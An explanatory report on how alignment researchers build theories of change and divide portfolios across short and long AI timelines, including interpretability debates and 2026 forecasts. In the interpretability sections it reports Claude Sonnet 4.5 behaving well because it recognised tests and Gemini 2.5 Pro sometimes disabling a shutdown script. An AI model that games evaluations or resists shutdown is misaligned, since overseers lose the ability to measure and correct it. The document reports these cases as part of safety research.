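# Theories of change for alignment research under short and long AI timelines, and how to divide a research portfolio between them

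## What a theory of change is and why it depends on AI timelines

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. The word "alignment" has several meanings, some of them incompatible. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it broadly, to include human values and norms as well as intentions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, much current research uses a narrower meaning in practice, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still largely do not understand what goals or values, if any, today's systems have. The narrower meaning suits people who have to judge projects, because they can at least check behaviour.

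Groups in AI companies, universities and non-profit organisations do alignment research, and most have more ideas than people. A portfolio is the set of projects among which a group, a funder or the whole field divides its effort. Researchers often argue for a project's place in the portfolio with a theory of change, which sets out the chain of causes from the work to its intended outcome and the assumptions behind each link. In alignment, that outcome is usually that very capable AI does not cause some disaster, so most of the chain has to be in place before that AI arrives, and nobody knows when it will.

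### Mapping backward from a goal

The term "theory of change" comes from the evaluation of social programmes. From the late 1950s, evaluators modelled how programmes produce their results, and the widely used "logical framework" set out inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes in sequence. *TOC Origins*, a short history of the method, credits its popularity to Carol Weiss. In a 1995 book from the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, Weiss argued that complex community programmes were hard to evaluate because their designers had never spelled out their assumptions. The designers could name a distant goal and list their activities, but had given little thought to the "mini-steps" in between. She asked them to lay out the outcomes they expected, in order, and then check whether each one occurred.

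Anderson's *The Community Builder's Approach to Theory of Change* turns this into a procedure. A group writes its long-term outcome at the top of a page and asks what must be true before that outcome can happen. It writes those preconditions underneath, asks the same question of each, and continues down to the earliest changes. Every precondition should be necessary, and together they should be sufficient. After listing the preconditions, the group asks which activities would produce each one and what it is assuming about why they would work.

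In alignment, the goal might be that no leading developer releases a model that hides dangerous aims from its testers. To achieve this, the people who decide on a release must act on warnings. They will need a test whose warnings they trust, and someone must first invent a test that works on models of that generation. Working backward from the goal in this way makes it much harder to overlook the release decision, for which a research group may have no plan. Researchers who reason forward start with the invention. They plan to study deception so that developers understand their models, so that the models are safer. Each step sounds reasonable, but the plan leaves out the release decision.

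The method has limits. In *Theories of Change for Transformation*, Thornton, Cramer and colleagues describe its use in a large international agricultural research programme that ran until 2021. They found that most of the benefits came from what project teams learned internally, and they say that the evidence on whether the approach improves outcomes still needs work. They also doubt that it helps every kind of research. They think plant breeding for drought resistance would benefit greatly, because breeders can match new varieties to farmers' needs, while basic genomics might not benefit much. Some alignment theory looks more like basic genomics, so it may not benefit much either.

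Anderson's guide includes the question of how long it will take to reach the goal. Community groups can often answer it loosely, because a neighbourhood programme that succeeds three years late has usually still done some good, but an alignment project with the same delay may do none.

### Timelines, transformative AI and takeoff

Timelines are a person's estimate of when AI will reach a specified level of capability. A probability distribution over years is the best form for this estimate, since a single date leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. The level matters as much as the date, and people who quote the same year often have different levels in mind.

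Transformative AI is the level that planners most often need to consider. The funder Open Philanthropy adopted the term in 2016 for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered this definition misunderstood it. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord offers more concrete signs, which are that AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because most plans should produce results before it, and because it will probably disrupt any that would produce them later. The threshold is vague, and Ord accepts that people might have trouble naming the year AI crossed it,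 even afterwards.

Automated AI research is an earlier and narrower milestone, reached when AI systems can do all the research and engineering needed to build better AI systems. It matters because better AI would then design better AI. If this feedback loop made progress very fast, the result would be what Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls an intelligence explosion. The loop could run through software alone, chip design, or chip production. Davidson and Houlden model the software loop in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. People inside AI companies are also considering the possibility, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ord is more sceptical of how people picture the research itself. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*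 lists fourteen common mistakes, including the assumption that AI research is "just hill-climbing", meaning a series of small steps up a measurable score.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The textbook chapter *Takeoff* distinguishes timelines, which concern when transformative AI arrives, from takeoff speed, which concerns what happens after it does. Forecasters choose different start and end points for this period. An Open Philanthropy analysis measured from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can automate 100%. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts from an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but faster and more cheaply, and ends at "wildly superhuman" capabilities. The two could give quite different lengths for the same events. If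 takeoff is fast, transformative AI arrives soon after AI research is automated, and a research group has little time to finish anything in between.

### Two projects and two arrival dates

Suppose a small group has to choose between two projects in late 2026. It could spend two years building a tool that helps a developer's staff search a language model's behaviour for signs of deception, or ten years developing a mathematical theory of when training gives a system the goals its designers intended. The tool would be ready in late 2028 and the theory in late 2036.

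If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the tool will either be ready a few weeks beforehand or come too late. Its usefulness then depends largely on whether a developer has been using a prototype since 2027. A project's payoff lag is the time between its start and the use of its results, and even for a quick project it tends to be longer than the building work. Still, the tool has some chance of mattering. The theory programme would be about a fifth of the way through and would have contributed almost nothing, apart from any early result that somebody happened to need. Hiring five times as many theorists would not necessarily have helped, because extra people cannot speed up research where each step needs the answer to the one before. Ord (2014) discusses this property, which he calls serial depth, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, and it was the consideration he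 felt least certain about.

If transformative AI arrives in 2040, the theory will have been finished for about four years, leaving others some time to turn it into methods. The tool will be twelve years old. It suited the language models of 2028, but the systems of 2040 may have a quite different design. Ord observes in *Broad Timelines* that nine years before he wrote it, there were no large language models, or even transformers, the neural-network design they use.

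So which project is better depends on when AI arrives. But Forethought points out that work aimed at an early arrival also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AI comes late, and the people who made the tool might be more valuable in 2040 than the tool itself. The theory programme also has a weakness in the 2040 case. In 2014, Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, because it could so easily address the wrong problem, or one that others would have solved anyway. That is a reason to wait, but a group that waited until 2032 to see how things develop would finish its ten years of theory in 2042, two years after AI arrives in that case.

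### Three scenarios for the world in which AI arrives

The arrival date also changes who will build the AI and who can use the research. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes three scenarios and dates each by when AI research is fully automated.

| Automated AI research by the end of | Who probably leads | Takeoff | Governments and institutions |
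|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (short) | One of today's leading American companies, very likely | Fast, mostly through software | Little adoption of AI outside the software industry, no major US spending on safety research, no binding treaties |
| 2035 (medium) | Probably still the US, with a substantial chance of China; perhaps a newer company or a state project | Probably slower | About ten years' experience of AI at today's level or better |
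| 2045 (long) | The US or China, about equally likely | Probably slower still | AI deep in the economy and society for some time |

Forethought expects a later arrival to bring a slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, software can improve faster than factories can, and AI will probably automate software research first, so an early explosion would be driven by the fastest feedback loop. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive, that delays the arrival and slows the takeoff.

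The column on who leads is based on judgement, and the two people who made estimates for the note differed somewhat. The first put the chance that the US rather than China wins the race at 95% in the short scenario, 80% in the medium one and 50% in the long one. The second estimated each country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it, and for 2045 suggested 50% for China and 35% for the US, which puts China ahead rather than level with the US.

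Researchers would also be in different positions. In the 2027 scenario, the AI safety field is fairly rich because it holds investments in AI companies, but it cannot spend most of the money usefully in time. It also has little opportunity to use human-level AI systems for safety work before much more capable ones exist. By 2045, the field has had about two more decades to learn and save, and a slower takeoff might let it use a great deal of AI labour. But leading AI development could equally have moved to China, where the field has few connections.

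Ord's comparison of 2028 with 2035 is similar. He expects 2028 to have much the same companies and technologies as today, and probably the same American president. By 2035, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies, China will have had thirteen years of export controls to build its own chip industry, and unemployment from AI may have changed what regulation is politically possible. The agreement is only weak confirmation, since Forethought published both pieces and neither tests its picture against data. Forethought also labels its own note rough. Still, the scenarios are specific enough for a research group to ask whether anyone in each scenario would use the group's results.

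Even the earliest date is still being forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

### How "short" and "long" have shifted

This report uses Forethought's dates for short (2027), medium (2035) and long (2045) timelines because the ordinary meaning of these words has changed a lot in a decade. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) took AI "soon" to mean within two decades and "later" to mean the five or so decades after that, and wrote that almost everyone thought the later period much more likely. In eight estimates he collected from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the median ratio of the probability of "soon" to that of "later" was 0.22, or a little under one chance in five for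 "soon" if AI came in either period. Ord's 2014 essay relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers.

Helen Toner (2025) wrote in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*, that "long" timelines had become "crazy short". She recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with short timelines argued that very advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, while their opponents saw no sign of it within 30. Many people who now count as having long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 to 20 years, according to Ord, so a forecast once considered short is now considered long.

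This holds for people who follow AI closely, but perhaps not for many others. A commenter on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a forum thread about the essay, described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. Readers of the older planning literature also have to convert its terms to today's scenarios. Cotton-Barratt's "soon" ran to 2035, so it covers both the short and medium scenarios. Ord's 2014 advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, which is roughly today's long scenario.

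### Likelihood, leverage and fit

Arguments about timelines often conflate three questions: how likely a scenario is, how far extra work could change its outcome, and which project suits it. The second is usually called leverage, and it does not include the scenario's probability.

Cotton-Barratt's paper shows why likelihood and leverage should be assessed separately. He accepted that AI was much more likely to come later, but still suspected that the field was neglecting the early scenarios. If AI came soon, fewer people would have worked on the problem by then, so each additional year of work would matter more. A reader commenting on the forum version of Ord's essay, *Broad Timelines*, agreed with many of his points but thought that most people should focus on short timelines. The reader gave early arrival a fairly high probability, but several of the reasons for this focus concerned leverage: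 the problem is more neglected now, it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present one, and the early scenarios are more dangerous. Forethought's note sets likelihood aside and finds that leverage depends on whether one has money or research skill to offer.

Fit varies widely between projects, as Forethought's examples show. Detailed plans that use existing techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon, whereas outreach to school and university students, or a strong AI safety community in China, needs longer timelines to produce results. Fit alone does not settle which projects to fund. The theory programme suits 2040 well, but a funder who thinks 2040 likely might still decline to fund it because plenty of other people will have taken up the problem by then.

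A research group's fit is also not evidence about when AI will arrive. Ord warns that government ministers told how wide the uncertainty is may believe whichever date they prefer within the credible range. A research group faces the same temptation, because its existing skills will suit some dates much better than others.

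## Writing a theory of change for an alignment project and testing it

A small group can map a project on one page by working backward from the outcome, with a row each for the outcome, the people who must act, what they need and by when, and the research. Beside each link, the group writes the assumption the link depends on. The table below does this for the two-year deception tool, assuming that transformative AI arrives in late 2029, a year after the tool should be ready.

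| Step | The deception tool | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | In late 2029, no leading developer releases a model that hides dangerous aims from its testers | The danger comes from a release, and not from a model that a company uses only internally |
| Who must act | The manager who approves releases, on the advice of the testing team | The manager can delay a release because of a warning |
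| What they need, and when | Results they trust a month before the decision, and practice on an earlier model by mid-2029 | The developer lets its staff use a tool from outside |
| Research | A finished tool by late 2028, and a prototype in the testing team's hands in 2027 | Deception in the models of 2027 looks enough like deception in those of 2029 |

The dates are set by counting back from the AI's arrival. If the testing team has to practise on an earlier model and needs some months to fit the tool into its routine, the research has to end about a year before the AI arrives, so "before transformative AI" would have been far too loose a deadline.

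An assumption belongs in the right-hand column only if it could turn out false. Nobody can check "the tool will be useful" until the end of the project, but the group can find out this month whether the manager has the authority to delay a release. It can also ask the testing team what result would change its advice. If the team replies that it never runs tests longer than a day, the group has learned something two years of research would not have shown.

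The assumption in the last row is harder to test, because the models of 2029 do not exist yet. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, describes a method for this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team starts from a theory of change and chooses a stepping-stone goal on its critical path, which it calls a North Star. It then looks for a "proxy task", an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star. Researchers can fit their method too closely to the proxy. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

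### Five routes from research to outcome

The shortest route from research to impact is for a developer to adopt the work. When Anthropic ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted this direction, known as a steering vector, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

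The Google DeepMind team uses this case as its worked example. People want to evaluate how aligned future models are, the North Star is to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Adoption is the step most sensitive to time, because developers have to add the method to their testing in time for the particular model that matters. Lindsey's team already worked inside the company. An outside group has to allow extra months to get access and perhaps to simplify its method, since the Google DeepMind team warns that nobody will use an overly complicated technique.

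Research can also matter as evidence, even if nobody uses the method again. For example, the 8% figure showed that a set of tests had stopped measuring alignment. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by how far its findings enable concrete decisions and interventions outside the field. They think the field lacks this standard more than it lacks new methods. The evidence could also reach governments and rival companies. Nanda (2022), in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, suggested that real examples of models that seem aligned but are deceptive would make it easier to coordinate a slowdown. Evidence has to arrive before the decision it is meant to inform, and a release meeting or a vote in parliament may come years before transformative AI.

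Research aimed at basic understanding needs a longer chain of steps, because someone else has to build a method on it. In *Piramid progress and plans*, a recent account of such work, the research group PIRAMID treats statistical physics as a possible language for describing what neural networks learn. The group argues in its latest preprint that one theory of this kind captures the overall bias of networks of finite width. It is also explaining the theory to a wider audience of interpretability researchers, which matters because the step from theory to method is the most sensitive to time. That step can start only when the theory is usable, and the theorists do not control how long other people take to complete it.

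Some projects matter mainly because of the researchers they train. The Google DeepMind team has given up its original aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks, but reports that the skills, tools and tastes its members gained transferred well to neglected safety problems outside their old field. For such projects, the time-sensitive link is between starting to train and doing useful work. A student who starts in 2027 would contribute almost nothing in the short scenario but might lead a laboratory in the long one.

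The newest route is to leave methods and problem statements for AI systems that do alignment research. The Google DeepMind team counts it as progress that researchers have systematised some investigations enough for AI agents to carry them out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out problems for the whole field, presumably for human readers, but an AI researcher could start from the same list. Open tools might serve the same purpose, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a suite for every model in the company's Gemma 3 family. This route has an earlier deadline than the others because the material has to be ready when AI systems can first use it, some time before they can do all AI research. Somebody also has to give them the computing time. Whether people should hand alignment research over to AI systems at all is a separate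 dispute.

### Multiplying the links

Putting a probability on each link makes it harder to hide a weak one. Suppose the group that builds the deception tool estimates a 0.7 chance of finishing in time and, if it finishes, a 0.3 chance that the tool works. If the tool works, there is a 0.4 chance that the developer adopts it. If the developer adopts it, there is a 0.25 chance that it is decisive, which means that the outcome is good with the tool and would have been bad without it. The chance that the project makes the difference is then

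0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.021,

or about one in fifty. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. No single link looks hopeless, and the product is still small. A chance of one in fifty may be well worth two years of a small team's time if the disaster is large enough, so the number is most useful for comparing projects and for finding the link where more effort would help most.

Now suppose that the AI arrives a year earlier, in late 2028.

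| Link | Arrival in late 2029 | Arrival in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in time | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Works | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adopted | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Decisive where adopted | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The project loses more than two thirds of its value because two links weaken together. The group has less time to finish, and a developer in a race has less patience for a new test. The other two links could move either way. The tool might work better, since the dangerous model would more closely resemble the ones it was built on, or worse, because the group had cut its own testing short. It might also be decisive more often if fewer rival tools existed by then. Raising that link from 0.25 to 0.35 brings the product for 2028 to 0.0084, still well below half of the figure for 2029.

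The product can understate a project's chance of success when the project has several routes. Suppose the tool project also has a 0.01 chance of being decisive as published evidence and a 0.01 chance through the people it trains. The routes are not independent, because a tool that finds nothing will also produce little evidence. The chance that at least one succeeds is between 0.021, if the smaller routes succeed only when adoption does, and 0.041, if no two routes ever succeed together. If the routes were independent, it would be 1 − (0.979 × 0.99 × 0.99), or about 0.04, nearly twice the figure for adoption alone.

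Correlation between the links of one route causes a different error. Multiplying the probabilities is exact if each one is conditional on the links before it, but people tend to estimate each link separately. Suppose half of all developers are careful. They adopt a working tool with probability 0.7, but it is decisive with probability only 0.1, because they have other safeguards. The careless half adopt it with probability 0.1, and it is decisive for them with probability 0.4. The averages are 0.4 and 0.25, as before. But the probability that a developer adopts the tool and it is decisive is 0.055, not 0.1, because the developers who would benefit most are the least likely to use it. The product for the whole route falls from 0.021 to about 0.012.

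Arrival dates have the opposite effect, because a late arrival makes a group more likely both to finish and to win over a developer. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, the chance of finishing is 0.45 if arrival is early and 0.95 if it is late, and the chance of adoption is 0.1 if early and 0.7 if late. The averages are again 0.7 and 0.4, but the correct product for the whole chain is about 0.027. A group should therefore calculate the chain's product separately for each arrival date and average the results.

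Researchers have already considered the length of a chain when choosing between routes. In the comments on Nanda's longlist, a reader understood that Rohin Shah was more excited about using interpretability during training than about audits that help companies coordinate, because the coordination route needs several things to go right at once. Shah added that it was "not an either-or".

### Interpretability from 2022 to 2026

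Interpretability researchers have argued in public about their theory of change for several years, so it is possible to see which links gave way.

Nanda's longlist, which he compiled in one to three hours while working at Anthropic, has 19 arguments for why reading a model's internal workings might reduce the risk of catastrophe. A small discussion group rated them. The top-rated argument was that interpretability would speed up other alignment research by showing why a model gives misaligned answers. Auditing models for deception came second, and helping rival developers trust one another came last. Members who valued the same research had different users and dates in mind, and they disagreed about whether to use the tools on finished models or during training. Nanda favoured auditing finished models. He thought that a model gets no feedback on how its thoughts look from inside, so it might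 be unable to hide them, and that training against a tool could break the tool. Others hoped that using the tools in training would steer a model away from deception before it became good at it.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argued against most of the list. Segerie thought that some other method would probably do better for almost any practical purpose, and that the field had no clear end point and relied too much on serendipity. One proposal was to list every feature in a model (every concept it represents internally) and check for dangerous ones. Segerie considered this doomed because danger is not a property of single features. A feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting dangerous guns. On auditing for deception, he cited Evan Hubinger's eight-level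 scale of interpretability, on which only the top two levels would help and the field had reached level two. He added that successful interpretability might speed up AI capabilities. He did not want the field to close, and he found a few of its ideas promising, including locating a model's goal and replacing it.

*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, accepts that he had three valid general reasons for doubt but points out that such a broad critique has to show that interpretability brings no noticeable gain in safety in the vast majority of possible worlds. A defender therefore needs only plausible assumptions about how things might go well. This is a fair point against the word "almost" in Segerie's title, but it is less useful to a funder who wants to know whether the next researcher would do more good elsewhere.

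By 2025 Nanda himself had come to think that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. The field had nonetheless grown from a handful of people to hundreds in five years, Wiblin reported. Late in 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had changed direction over the past year.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues partly from results. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many parts, each meant to stand for one concept. It had predicted that classifiers built on these parts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than the simple steering vector in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. They were still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a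 model's internal record of which people and places it can recall facts about. AI models had also begun to show signs of scheming and of awareness of tests, so researchers could directly study some behaviour that had once been hypothetical.

Timelines also played a part, because the team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It thinks AI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that results in that window are especially valuable. It says it would still prefer quick feedback if AI were 20 years away, so a reader with long timelines can reject the urgency and still accept much of the advice. The team calls complete reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and thinks that, more often than not, the next researcher to join would do more good on problems with a measurable task.

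Segerie had predicted that if DeepMind found deception in a language model, it would far more likely have done so by ordinary prompting than by interpretability alone. One of the team's own cases supports him. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Without examining the model's internals, the researchers read its written reasoning, changed the prompt, and found that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The Sonnet 4.5 audit is evidence in favour of interpretability, because the behavioural tests had failed and work on the model's internals helped to repair them. But it does not fully vindicate the original programme, because the team describes it as an application of internals rather than an advance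 in understanding. The team also notes a possible flaw, that the steering vector might itself contain something related to misalignment, although it doubts this happened.

An interpretability researcher at OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that future AI will probably look very different from current models and that a developer who knows why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail. The essay also disputes that ambitious work lacks feedback, and cites progress since 2022. Explaining one simple behaviour then took more than two dozen of a model's attention heads, each with 64 channels. The researcher's group can now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the group trained new models that were easier to interpret, so the results are not fully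 comparable, and the essay concedes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures.

One commenter replied that full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable, because no person can hold that much detail in mind, but still wanted most of the ambitious projects in the overall portfolio. Another thought "promising" should mean the research could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labour. So at least some people on the two sides would fund similar work but disagree about how much.

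Both lines of work have continued. The Google DeepMind team has since investigated which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-relevant properties, a question of the kind it had recommended. New work on the ambitious side in 2026 included a workshop on statistical physics and a collection of models that nobody has yet interpreted. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, which gives some idea of how much work remains. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to the Google DeepMind team's new direction. It argues that studying internals takes extra work, yet the results must compete with those of simpler methods, so research survives by winning that comparison, whether or not it produces any understanding. The Google DeepMind team would readily accept the comparison, since it tells researchers to try simple methods first. But if the ambitious side is right that understanding will matter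 most for systems unlike today's, selecting research this way does real harm that no test of current models will reveal.

### Four common faults

Some theories of change don't name who will use the research. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, summarizes the case for pragmatic interpretability by saying that researchers will apply their skills to concrete problems and so rapidly develop monitoring and control tools with an immediate, measurable impact. A survey has to be brief, but a group that adopted this summary as its own plan would not know who to give the finished tool to. A project has this fault if nobody on it can name the team that will receive the result, or if nobody has spoken to that team.

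The same sentence has no date, since "rapidly" could mean next spring or 2031. A group can check for this fault by rereading its plan on the assumption that transformative AI will arrive five years sooner. If no step would change, the plan does not depend on a date and cannot help anyone choose between projects under different timelines.

A link may also restate the hope, which shows when nobody can describe an observation that would prove the link false. "We will understand the model, so it will be safer" is a plain example, but technical versions can be difficult to spot. A Google DeepMind team working on sparse autoencoders measured how closely the separate parts, added together, reproduced the model's original activity. A smaller error was supposed to mean better understanding. The team later found it hard to say what a smaller error meant if it was still above zero, or how small it would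 have to be. They felt they had learned little about their main question in the first six months.

People also write the justification after they have chosen the project. Segerie recalls that he wondered how to reuse his background in mathematics and machine learning, and went into interpretability without asking many questions. He saw the same pull in others at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, where 14 of the 16 final research projects in June 2023 were on interpretability. That summer another researcher ran a workshop session, written up as *Impact stories for model internals*, to help people already excited about the area think through what they were aiming for and why.

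A justification of this kind can still be correct, and choosing work that suits one's skills is often sensible. The fault shows when critics refute one argument and a group replaces it with another without changing the project. The group can check itself by writing an equally careful theory of change for a rival project it does not want to do.

### Research that cannot name its use in advance

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks this procedure can do harm. In a comment on Segerie's critique, he called it the wrong type of reasoning for novel science, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He repeated the objection in response to the Google DeepMind team, asking readers to picture Newton or Darwin, before inventing their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world and considering only plans that would work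 within ten years. Looking back on his longlist, Nanda largely agreed with Ngo's and Shah's replies to Segerie. He preferred to keep many possible uses in mind rather than reason backward from one "specific and fragile" theory of change.

In reply to Ngo's later comment, Shah said that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, so people who think such steps can reduce the risk should generally favour them. Another commenter observed that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries everyone. Newton and Darwin are remembered because they succeeded, so their examples show that a great discovery can happen without a theory of change, but not that a given exploratory project is likely to succeed. They also had no deadline, whereas a discovery made in 2028 would have hardly any time to become a method that some developer uses if transformative AI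 arrived in 2029. Ngo's objection is therefore much stronger for someone who expects transformative AI in 2045.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights. Its members think some researchers should do it, but disagree about how much the field needs. They worry that too many researchers already do it because they enjoy it.

Researchers on an exploratory project can still write down where they will look, when they will stop to check, and what would count as a result. The Google DeepMind team advises starting in a setting that several theories of change would make useful, such as the behaviour of current frontier models, and exploring freely for a fixed period. It aims for two weeks. At the end, the researchers look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference, and they may choose the task after the fact. If they find none,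 they may extend the period once, again with a fixed end. Work on new model designs gives slower feedback and needs longer periods. Lindsey's team at Anthropic follows its curiosity with fewer restrictions and uses objective tasks mainly as a last check. The Google DeepMind team accepts this from a group with an unusually good record, but doubts that many of its readers could do the same.

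## Turning AI forecasts into a range of planning dates

Forecasters mostly publish dates for capabilities, but a theory of change needs the date by which someone must be using the research. To convert the first into the second, a research group chooses the event that would end its chance to help, estimates how likely that event is in each period, and subtracts the time that adoption will take.

### Choosing the event

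In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists the events that a timeline might refer to, including the creation of a system with particular abilities, its effects on the physical world, the moment when humans are no longer involved in AI research, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the real deadline for alignment research, but people might not recognise it when it passes, so planners need a stand-in. Ord uses transformative AI, which he described as "the deadline for alignment" in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin.

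The economic effects of AI could come much later than the capability. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it an even chance of arriving by 2034. He gives an even chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of AGI's arrival. Ord told Wiblin that even an extraordinarily intelligent system would lack experience, and might need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

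A group that studies unemployment can add this delay to its deadline, but an alignment group usually can't, because a developer can use a new system for its own research before anyone outside has seen it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research in 2026. It found that unreleased models were behind the company's recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the danger begins with internal use, the deadline may pass before the public hears of the model.

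The group then subtracts the time users need. The deception tool needed about a year for fitting and practice, so if the dangerous AI arrives in late 2031, the tool's planning date is late 2030.

### Why Ord recommends a wide distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay dated March 2026, Ord argues that people should respond to lasting expert disagreement by spreading their probability over many years. First, well-informed people from several fields still disagree, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence. Settling on a narrow range requires assuming that peers who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, although between equals the other person sees more clearly half the time. Second, many of these experts, including some known for confident early dates, have wide distributions themselves.

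Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divides this distribution by American presidential terms: 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. Ord's own distribution, for transformative AI, is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He gave the same median in July, when he also said he could not rule out transformative AI arriving in nine months.

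A planner who reduces such a distribution to one date loses most of the information in it. On Kokotajlo's figures, AI is most likely to arrive in the next presidential term, but someone who prepared only for that term would be wrong almost two times in three. His distribution gives a 28% chance that AI arrives by January 2029, about when the group would finish its two-year deception tool (late 2028), and a 24% chance that it arrives after January 2037, when the ten-year theory programme would be complete. Planning only for his median of 2030 would ignore both possibilities, so the tool would look safe and the theory worthless. Planning only for Ord's median of 2038 would make the theory seem just in time and nothing seem urgent, although he gives AI about a one in five chance of arriving in the next five years.

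Ord's argument from disagreement is weaker if some of the experts are not peers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were among those who most underestimated AI progress. AI experts did better but still predicted too little progress, while company leaders predicted slightly too much. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. However, most forecasters rightly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Eighteen months of benchmark scores are a reason to give forecasters who expected slow progress less weight on capabilities, but they don't show who is right about an event that has not happened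 yet.

### Where the forecasts stand in late 2026

AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now has the earliest dates of the main forecasters. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This is roughly the point at which AI research is automated. All the authors think it will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

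METR's report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, influenced these numbers most. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that roughly 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that using AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the probability of reaching that speedup by November 2026 was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They then extrapolated using several methods, which produced dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

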